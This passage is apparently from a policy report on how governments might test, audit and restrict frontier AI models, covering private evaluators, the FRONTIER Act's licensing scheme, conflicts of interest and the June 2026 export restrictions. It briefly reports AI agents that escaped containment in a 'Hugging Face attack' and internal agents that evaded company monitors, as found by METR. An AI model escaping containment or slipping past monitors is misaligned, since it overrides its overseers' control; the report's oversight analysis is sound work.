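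It therefore makes more sense to divide the work by type of test than to choose one kind of tester. Government staff should run the tests that use classified knowledge or involve models without safeguards in the most dangerous fields. Private evaluators can test ordinary jailbreaks and check whether a company follows its own rules. Governments should still repeat a few of the private tests, without announcing in advance which ones, because an agency that never runs a test will find it hard to judge whether an evaluator is careful.

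### Who checks the NSA

The NSA has unusual skill in cyberattacks and cleared staff who can design realistic ones, but it is less clearly suited to being the only judge of the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch its errors. The paper also notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company that was refused could not tell why.

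The NSA also has its own interest in the models it tests. It collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into computer systems, and a model that would be dangerous if others had it may be useful for that work. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the order told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Outsiders cannot be sure whether an agency that wants to use a model is judging its dangers fairly when the benchmark, the threshold and the results are all secret.

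The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These non-profit laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for government sponsors. They already have secure buildings and staff who know both AI and cybersecurity, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

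Having a second team review the test before the decision would probably catch technical mistakes. It would do less to guard against the NSA's own interests, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the centres and already pays for much of their work. The centres would be independent of the companies but not of the government. The proposal would be stronger if the centres also sent their assessments to the congressional intelligence committees, and if the NSA had to explain any disagreement with them in writing. Publishing criteria for trusted partners has little downside, since a list of required security practices would reveal nothing about how the models performed.

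### When the agency misses its own deadline

Adding another assessor also takes time, and the executive order allows at most 30 days. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has pointed out that a testing deadline is binding only to the extent that the agency can meet it. The length of a law's testing window matters less than what happens if the tests are unfinished when it ends.

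Suppose, to use invented numbers, that testing a model takes 20 working days and the agency can test two models at a time. In a year with 250 working days, it can finish 25 models. If developers submit 40, the agency cannot fully test 15 of them. If the rules let developers release a model once the deadline passes, those 15 go on sale without a full test. If developers must wait for the result, the shortage of testers delays those 15 models whether or not they are dangerous.

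Both rules create bad incentives. If a developer may release a model when the agency hasn't responded in time, it gains by submitting the model at a busy time or answering technical questions slowly. If the developer must wait for a response, the agency has less reason to hurry, and companies will press it to pass models after a token test.

UK AISI faced a mild version of this problem when it ran out of time to finish testing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the model anyway, and no law required it to wait.

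When time for testing is short, an agency can test the most novel models first and check the others only briefly. It can also pause the testing period when a developer changes the model or fails to supply what the testers need. It should always record which planned tests it did and did not finish for each model, and give that record to the officials who decide on release. Otherwise, they may mistake an untested model for one that passed.

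## Licensing and supervising private evaluators

A government short of testers can leave the testing to private firms and supervise them. Officials then have to decide what the firms must examine and how to tell whether they did it properly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious frontier AI bills in the US Congress. Two, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private assessors licensed by the government. The third, the SAFE AI Act, would use government testers.

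The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, argues that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". But a private firm that needs business from the companies it assesses has an incentive to go easy on them, and supervision mostly involves weakening that incentive.

### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, or judge whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a framework requires a biology test before each release and extra safeguards if the model scores above 70%. A compliance audit would check whether staff tested the right version, what it scored, and whether any required safeguards were on at launch. An adequacy assessment would examine whether 70% is a sensible threshold, how well the test reflects real attacks, and whether the safeguards would stop one. A developer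 that set its threshold at 99% could pass the compliance audit every year and still release dangerous models.

Compliance is much easier to audit. The framework supplies the standard, and two competent auditors who read the same records should usually agree. The audit can also find serious problems, such as a safeguard that staff wrongly believed was running. But as with SB 53, a developer that has promised little can easily comply.

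There is no agreed standard for adequacy. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge, with little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise. One assessor could accept the 70% threshold and another reject it, both for defensible reasons. An assessor who wants to please a client can therefore be lenient without writing anything false. A government that asks private firms to judge adequacy needs to supervise them more closely than one that asks them only to check compliance.

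Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, requires developers to commission an outside audit every year. Yearly audits are frequent enough for things that change slowly, such as who may approve a release, but not for models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and, within ten weeks, gave UK AISI a successor to test. A finding about one model could be out of date long before the next audit, so officials who rely on annual audits also need a way to order another after a major change.

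### What a full audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most ambitious plan for private auditing. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would therefore cover compliance and at least part of adequacy.

Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk to examine:

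- people misusing a model on purpose, for example for cyberattacks;
- a model behaving in ways nobody intended, whether through error or by pursuing the wrong goal;
- theft of a model or of users' data;
- social harms that emerge from wide use, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

The last item goes well beyond the catastrophic risks that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover. It would require different experts and much more work, so a regulator with few auditors may prefer to leave it to consumer-protection agencies.

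The audit covers the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws conclusions about the whole. For example, an auditor might find that a model refuses dangerous requests and conclude that the developer has its risks under control, even though the weights are poorly guarded and staff use a version without safeguards.

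To show how far readers can rely on an audit, the plan sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

AAL-1 corresponds to best practice as of early 2026. At this level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general.

AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more access to non-public information, so that auditors rely less on the company's statements and can assess risk across the whole organisation.

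AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors would take less for granted at each level, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Reaching these levels would require pilot projects with willing developers and research into new methods.

Suppose a developer says that its monitors cover every AI agent working inside the company. At AAL-1, auditors could study the developer's description of the monitors and test them on one product. At AAL-2, they could also interview engineers and compare the claim with internal logs. METR did something like this on a small scale at Anthropic in March and found agents that the monitors missed. At AAL-4, auditors would have to rule out that the company had hidden a group of machines from them, perhaps by accounting for all of its computing power. Nobody currently knows how to do that reliably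 without exposing many secrets.

A regulator can use these levels to keep people from mistaking a modest audit for a strong one. An AAL-1 report that finds no problems means that the company's account was consistent and the tested system behaved well, but someone could still have misled the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Auditors would periodically review slow-moving matters such as governance, do extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and use software to watch for daily changes. This would address the main weakness of an annual audit, but it would require auditors to be present more or less permanently.

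Many of the people who wrote the plan work for organisations that could be hired for some of this work, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know from experience what audits involve, but they also stand to gain from demand for them. The paper is more persuasive about what auditors should examine than about whether enough auditors exist.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would turn several of these ideas into legal duties. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House energy committee. Trahan has since revised it, but the details below come from the July version (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

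The bill sorts developers into tiers by size, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. Every tier is limited to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Tier | Size over the past 36 months, with affiliates | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
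| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; commission an annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO to judge whether risk is acceptable |

The spending test is a good idea because it identifies companies building powerful models before those models earn much. But a developer has to pass both tests to enter a tier. A company with no rich affiliate that spent $12 billion on AI over three years and earned $3 billion would be large but not very large, so no IVO would assess it. If it kept its models for internal use and earned almost nothing, it would not need a compliance audit either. Regulators could raise all of these thresholds but not lower them, even though the cost of reaching a given level of ability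 tends to fall.

The annual audit covers compliance only. The auditor must have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, along with any departures and the reasons for them. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. One provision entitles officials to the redacted report, while another requires developers to send them an unredacted copy of anything redacted. Congress would need to resolve this inconsistency, because an official who sees only the redacted version is little better informed than the public.

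IVOs have the harder task of judging adequacy. To get a licence, a firm submits a plan that describes its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with the technology. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must then find that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

Once a developer has retained an IVO, the assessment is continuous and covers internal use of models as well as public release. The steps are as follows:

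1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It lists weaknesses, recommended corrections and any limits on the IVO's access.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within seven more days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings, together with that opinion.
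5. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplementary report.

Sending the report to the developer and officials at the same time is valuable because the developer cannot negotiate over the wording before officials see it, as it can when it reviews an evaluator's draft. Officials can also demand the unredacted report and overrule excessive redactions in the public version. No official has those powers over METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research.

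The most urgent duty applies when an IVO determines that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must then refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The 72 hours run from the IVO's determination, so an assessor who suspects such a risk could spend two weeks collecting evidence without missing the deadline. Some delay is reasonable, since a false alarm could stop a major product, but an assessor who fears losing a client could also use the time to avoid reaching a conclusion. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring IVOs to record the date they first considered that a model might pose such a risk.

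The bill's definition of acceptable risk causes more difficulty. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Weighing them is a political judgement as well as a technical one. Suppose an IVO thinks that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths, or ten expected deaths, and that it will also speed up medical research. Whether the model passes depends on how many lives the IVO expects the research to save, which is largely a guess, and on whether ten expected deaths from a catastrophe should count the same as ten lives saved elsewhere. Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards. Without them, private firms would decide how much danger the public should accept, and each might decide differently.

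The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, covers the licensing, the penalties for developers of up to $1 million per violation per day and the 72-hour referral, but omits the bill's broad immunity from lawsuits for IVOs. Officials who use the summary should therefore read the bill's text too.

Trahan released a summary of her revised version on November 19, according to Targeted News Service, with the full text to follow. The biggest known change concerns state laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill no longer overrides stronger ones, though it still relies on IVOs. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new auditing, transparency and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, and its sponsors named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law they meant. *FRONTIER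 Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticised that clause and the lack of a whistleblower channel. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Until Congress settles on a text, a regulator should treat the July thresholds and deadlines as provisional.

Even if the bill passed quickly, the assessments would take time to begin. If it became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by June 30. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO at the end of September, very large developers would have a year, until the end of September 2028, to retain one. If no suitable firm applied for a license, the duty to retain one would never start.

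### The December 31 deadline

The White House has moved faster by asking companies to volunteer. On September 29, six companies signed the Joint Commitment with President Trump, which contained safety promises but no dates. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that his AI task force agreed on the first dates with the companies on December 3. By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

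The accord has no penalty for missing a deadline, but the companies still have some reason to comply, if only because the press will notice who is late. The terms of an auditor's contract matter far more than its date, because a company can meet a hiring deadline by signing on December 31, before the auditor has examined anything.

An official who wants to know what one of these appointments is worth could ask to see the contract and check the following:

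- whether the auditor examines compliance, adequacy or both;
- whether it can see internal models and talk to staff without a manager present;
- who can change or block its report;
- whether the company can dismiss it early;
- what else the company buys from it or gives it.

In a letter to Senate leaders in September, ARI (2026) and other groups called for mandatory, independent audits, arguing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". That is a fair description of the legal position, but voluntary audits can still be useful as a trial. By the spring, six companies may have contracts, working methods and complaints that legislators could learn from, if somebody collects them.

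### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Company accounts are the best-known case of private auditing, and the best-known failure is Arthur Andersen's audit of the American energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and about $27 million for other work, and Andersen would have risked both payments by objecting to the accounts. Andersen approved accounts in which Enron used complicated arrangements to hide debts and overstate profits. Enron collapsed in December 2001.

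Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. But American companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would let AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators. Regulations would have to specify whether an evaluator's free access to a developer's models counts as a financial interest when the evaluator uses that access for other work.

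A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers stronger evidence about remedies than the history of one scandal. Polluting factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories and changed the terms for about half, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent engineers to repeat some measurements and, in the second year, paid auditors more for accurate work.

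Under the old terms, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were often higher. Auditors on the new terms were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on auditors to understate it.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not establish which change had the most effect. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging a safety framework, because a second engineer can check the reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. But the basic conflict of interest is the same, and the size of the effect suggests that ordinary professional pride is a weak defence when the client chooses and pays the evaluator.

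Under the July FRONTIER Act, developers could also shop for a lenient assessor, because each IVO proposes its own methods and the developer picks among the licensed firms. A developer in a hurry would prefer an IVO that accepts the developer's own results over one that insists on testing a version without safeguards. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for building a "competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". But if developers choose the IVO, firms will compete to be quick, cheap and agreeable. They would have more reason to compete on care if a regulator or an insurer made the choice.

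The most direct remedy is for the regulator to assign the assessor and pay it from fees paid by all developers. The July bill already directs the Under Secretary to collect fees from large developers to cover registration costs, so Congress could extend that system to pay IVOs. Brundage and colleagues say only that alternatives to payment by the audited company should be "urgently explored".

When the regulator assigns the evaluator, it might choose a firm that lacks the right expertise, or one that also works for the developer's closest rival. Letting the developer object for a stated reason would address both problems. Political pressure is harder to guard against. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence, but the FRONTIER Act gives the licensing power to an official appointed by the Commerce Secretary. A president in a dispute with an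 AI company could press that official to assign the company a hostile assessor. Choosing at random from a list of qualified firms, as in Gujarat, would make that much harder.

If a government lets developers choose their own IVOs, it can at least make it easier to see when they shop around for a lenient one. Publicly traded American companies must announce a change of auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the old one, which then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. The same rule would suit developers that change IVOs. Regulators could also set minimum tests that every IVO must run, and forbid developers to end a contract early without permission.

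### Too few firms

These remedies all depend on having competent assessors to choose from, but few organisations have examined a frontier developer from the inside, and most of those are small.

A shortage of qualified evaluators weakens their independence as well as slowing the work. Suppose that three firms are qualified and six developers each need one. Each firm has two clients, and losing one would halve its income. A large accounting firm has enough clients that it can usually afford to lose one, although Andersen's Houston office depended heavily on Enron. The regulator would also hesitate to revoke a licence, because two developers would lose their evaluator and the other two firms would have to take on 50% more work. After Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four firms were left to audit most of the largest American companies, and governments have worried since then about losing another.

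Subcontracting helps to some extent. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO give part of an assessment to a specialist, such as a biosecurity laboratory, while remaining responsible for the whole. The specialist would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation, so that a firm could qualify in one speciality before it is ready to audit a whole company. The FRONTIER Act would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can take on and how independent they are.

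Regulators may feel pressure to license weak firms so that the system can start. They would do better to begin with compliance audits, which more firms can do well, and to require adequacy assessments only from the few largest developers. The FRONTIER Act's tiers roughly follow this pattern.

### People who change sides

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of people. A regulator therefore has to worry about assessors who hope for a job at the developer, and about assessors who used to work there, because they may be judging decisions they helped make.

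Waiting periods are the usual remedy for conflicts of interest when staff move between assessors and the companies they assess. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an audit firm generally cannot audit a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions. A year is a long time in AI, so assessors' fees may have to be high enough to pay people while they wait.

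People also move between auditors and regulators. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. KPMG staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and had improved their paperwork for those audits. The lists came from people who had left the PCAOB for KPMG or hoped to. A regulator that licenses IVOs should expect them to hire its former staff, and should share its inspection plans with very few people.

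Rotation limits how attached an assessor can become to a client. Sarbanes-Oxley requires an audit's lead partner to change every five years but lets the firm stay, while the European Union generally requires large companies to change firms after ten years. The July FRONTIER Act contains no rotation rule, though regulations could add one. Five years would be far too long for frontier AI. But there are so few firms to rotate among, and changing the lead assessor every two years or so while keeping some of the team would lose less knowledge of the developer's systems than changing the whole firm.

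### Checking the auditors' work

Repeat checks are probably the most useful remedy for bad audits, because a second team cannot reproduce the findings whether the first assessor was lazy, incompetent or dishonest.

A regulator can supervise an IVO without rechecking all of its findings. Suppose it rechecks a random 20% and always notices a false finding when it looks. Its chance of catching the IVO is 20% if there is one false finding, about 67% (1 − 0.8^5) if there are five, and about 89% if there are ten. The regulator would soon detect habitual leniency, but would probably miss a single lenient finding, even on the most important question. Regulators should therefore recheck every decisive finding and a random sample of the rest.

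The same numbers can be used to work out how severe the penalty has to be. If a false finding lets the IVO keep a contract worth $2 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, discovery must cost the IVO more than $10 million for the false finding to lose it money on average. Losing its licence could cost that much, if the regulator is willing to revoke it.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, including to reproduce earlier findings or after a critical safety incident. The Act does not expressly require a different firm to do the extra assessment, though a repeat by the original assessor would be of little use. Government testers could do some of this work.

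A finding can be checked only if the evidence still exists. Developers change models constantly, and records disappear, as many did after the Hugging Face attack. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made as events happen. The July bill requires developers and IVOs to keep the material behind each assessment for at least five years, but this doesn't cover evidence the IVO failed to ask for. A regulator could also require developers to keep a working copy of each model version that an IVO assessed, and complete logs for the period.

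Financial auditing suggests that inspections have to be permanent. More than 20 years after Congress created the PCAOB, its inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The board picks many audits because they are risky, so the average audit is probably better. Still, the audit firms had experience and detailed standards that AI assessors lack.

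Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that would write standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw a firm's accreditation. It could pay higher salaries than a government department and might be better protected from politics. But it would compete with IVOs, developers and public institutes for the same specialists, so a country with a capable testing institute may do better to give that institute the job.

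### What an auditor stands to lose

Investors who lose money can sue an auditor that approved false accounts, which gives auditors a strong reason to be careful. The July FRONTIER Act would largely remove that incentive for IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO knowingly approved an unsafe model that then caused $2 billion of damage in a cyberattack but injured nobody, the companies affected could not sue it. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its verification section sets fines only for developers.

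There is a serious argument for protecting evaluators from liability. The bill sets the same threshold for a catastrophe as SB 53, and a claim for more than $1 billion in damage would bankrupt any existing evaluator. Insurers might refuse to cover the work. Small non-profits with the best technical skills would stay out, worsening the shortage. Fear of lawsuits can also lead assessors to qualify their reports so heavily that officials learn very little from them.

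Under the July bill, the main penalty for an IVO is the loss of its licence. The Under Secretary's rules must provide for revoking it if models the IVO verified fail to keep risk acceptable, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This exception gives the IVO a good reason to report problems, but it may also lead the IVO to list every conceivable weakness to protect itself. Officials would then have to work out which ones it considered dangerous. Requiring the IVO to rank its recommendations would help them.

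Congress could keep small firms in the market without giving IVOs complete immunity. It could make them liable for negligence up to a fixed multiple of their fee and require them to carry insurance for that amount. With a fee of $5 million and a cap of ten times the fee, an IVO would risk $50 million. An insurer could price that risk, and the loss would still be serious. The insurer would also have a reason to check the IVO's methods. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection only for auditors who follow established best practice, and warn against leaving a gap in liability. An IVO that knowingly approves a dangerous model should have no cap, whether the damage is to people or to property.

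## Deciding what happens when a model fails

A test result does not stop a model unless someone has the authority to act on it. OpenAI's leaders, for example, made their own decision to release GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating for cybersecurity. A government that wants a say in such decisions needs rules on which results justify action, who has to prove what, what officials may order and for how long, and how a developer can appeal. In June 2026, the US government restricted two leading models without having published such rules.

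### The restrictions of June 2026

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which five Democratic senators signed. The department cited a national security concern but did not say what it was. Later accounts described it as a narrow jailbreak finding.

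The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew all the controls on June 30. The public explanations for the withdrawal differ. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled technology reaches the wrong people. According to Fortune (2026), he also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributed the change to extra safeguards. An outsider cannot tell from these statements what test the models had failed or what they had to do to pass it.

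Also on June 26, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of launching it openly as planned. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad release.

Hashim and colleagues wrote on December 4 that requiring approval for each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same argument, adding that OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so its consent was not entirely free. But the events of that summer show only that the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already on sale and persuaded OpenAI to delay a launch until officials were satisfied. No statute requires approval, and Executive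 Order 14409 expressly does not authorise it. Two cases in one month do not show that later releases needed clearance too, and the secrecy of the White House framework makes this hard to check.

The June order was also a poor match for the problem, because Americans can use a jailbreak as easily as foreigners can and a restriction based on nationality would not have fixed the weakness. The senators added that customers who fear sudden shutdowns may turn to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the order. That rise reflects investors' expectations and does not show whether customers switched.

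Members of both parties asked Commerce to provide its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria within a week, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). In August, the senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness or an unacceptable capability, which any law on restricting models has to specify.

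### Six ways to make the decision

China and the European Union already have rules for restricting models. In the United States there are four proposals, all from the second half of 2026.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, as Targeted News Service reported. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed mandatory government testing before release, run by the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

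The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have the government set safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary temporary emergency powers. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. It would let only a federal court block a model, at the government's request.

| Design | Who decides | What triggers action | What can follow | If officials do nothing |
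|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department, relying on IVOs | Any planned release of an advanced model | Approval or refusal | The developer has to wait |
| China's 2023 measures | The Cyberspace Administration of China | A public AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | A security assessment and registration | The developer has to wait |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Secretary and CAISI | A failure to meet government standards, or unacceptable danger | A block on release, limits on growth, an emergency halt | The developer may release a model that meets the standards |
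| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or restriction for 45 or 90 days | The developer may release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court, when Commerce petitions it | A risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A court order blocking the model | The developer may release |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A breach of the act, or serious concern about an EU-wide risk | Fines, required safeguards, restriction or withdrawal | The model stays on the market |

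China's system is the oldest of these, but it is of limited use as a template for safety testing. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, explains that it applies to public services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization", and that it is closely tied to information control. The rules clearly cover a chatbot that might spread forbidden political views, but they do not single out a model for being good at hacking. The Chinese example does show that a government can review AI services before launch without halting the industry, and that officials can use such a review for purposes other than safety.

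### Where to set the threshold

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both use roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as the level of harm that justifies stopping a model. No test measures whether a model would cause that much harm. GPT-6.2 Astra took over UK AISI's simulated network in all 12 runs, but that result does not show how much money a real attack would cost. An official would have to estimate who would use the model, which systems they would attack, and how well the victims would defend themselves.

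Under the July FRONTIER Act, the harm must also be "present or impending" and come from a single incident. Ten separate cyberattacks that each cost $200 million would do $2 billion of damage, but none would reach the threshold. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, had no single-incident condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. To act on the Hugging Face attack, officials would have had to argue that agents which had escaped once might do far worse next time, a forecast about a research model they had never tested.

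The bill sets a much lower threshold for requiring a report than for issuing an order. Under the July text, a developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. The difference is sensible, since a shutdown may do a developer great harm while a report is a minor burden. But the gap is wide enough that an official who received an alarming report could not use the emergency section to require a moderate precaution, such as limiting who can use the model, unless a catastrophe was also imminent.

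Government standards could fill that gap. A standard might require any model that can take over a defended network without help to have safeguards that withstand skilled attackers for a set number of hours. Testers can measure both the capability and the safeguards, and developers would know in advance what they had to achieve. The SAFE AI Act would let the government set standards broadly like this. In September, ARI and its allies asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government rather than AI companies. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), Anthropic's draft bill would never let the Commerce Department define what counts as a safe model.

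The objection to standards is that the science behind them is weak. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues that experts still cannot tell when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. A standard written in early 2026 might have relied on tests that the best models passed by the autumn. Officials therefore need to be able to revise the tests quickly, and should say only that a model that meets the standard has passed certain tests, not that it is safe.

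The SAFE AI Act also has an unusual kind of threshold. It would let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. A company could exceed a limit under one method and comply under another, so a regulator would have to choose the benchmarks and the formula in advance. The company could then keep its score down by neglecting those benchmarks. Computing power is easier to measure, but METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, so limiting compute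 growth alone would probably not have prevented it. A rule that a named person must approve each major training run and be able to explain what it changes would be easier to check than either limit.

### Who has to prove what

Tests of AI models are often inconclusive, so it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. If a developer needs approval, its model stays off the market until officials are satisfied, whereas uncertainty works in the developer's favour if the government has to justify a block.

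Neither side can meet a strict burden of proof. If the law required near-certainty that a model was safe, officials would have to refuse most frontier models, because failed tests cannot provide it. Requiring near-certainty of danger would often force officials to wait until somebody had already used the model to do harm.

Anthropic's draft strongly favours the developer. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to bring its own detailed case to a federal court, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Calvin also thinks the draft's limits on state courts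 would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the policies to Politico as sensible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. Hashim likes the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated research, but thinks it mainly protects a company that an unpredictable administration has targeted.

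Anthropic's experience in June supports involving a court. A judge does not depend on the president for a job, has to hear both sides and gives reasons in public. Judges can also act within days in an emergency. But a judge has no laboratory, and one who is barred from deferring to anyone's expertise would have to settle alone a technical dispute between two sets of specialists. The one-sided list of harms is harder to defend, because a court that weighs the harm from a shutdown should also weigh the harm from doing nothing.

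The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first on a "preliminary determination" and justify the order afterward at a fast-track hearing, if the developer asked for one. This seems the better arrangement for a model already in use, since a few days of mistaken suspension usually do less damage than a few days of a real catastrophe. For planned releases, a law could also split the burden of proof by subject, so that each side proves what it is best placed to know. The developer would have to prove that it had run the required tests properly and supplied the records, and the government would have to prove that the results showed unacceptable danger.

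### What officials can order, and for how long

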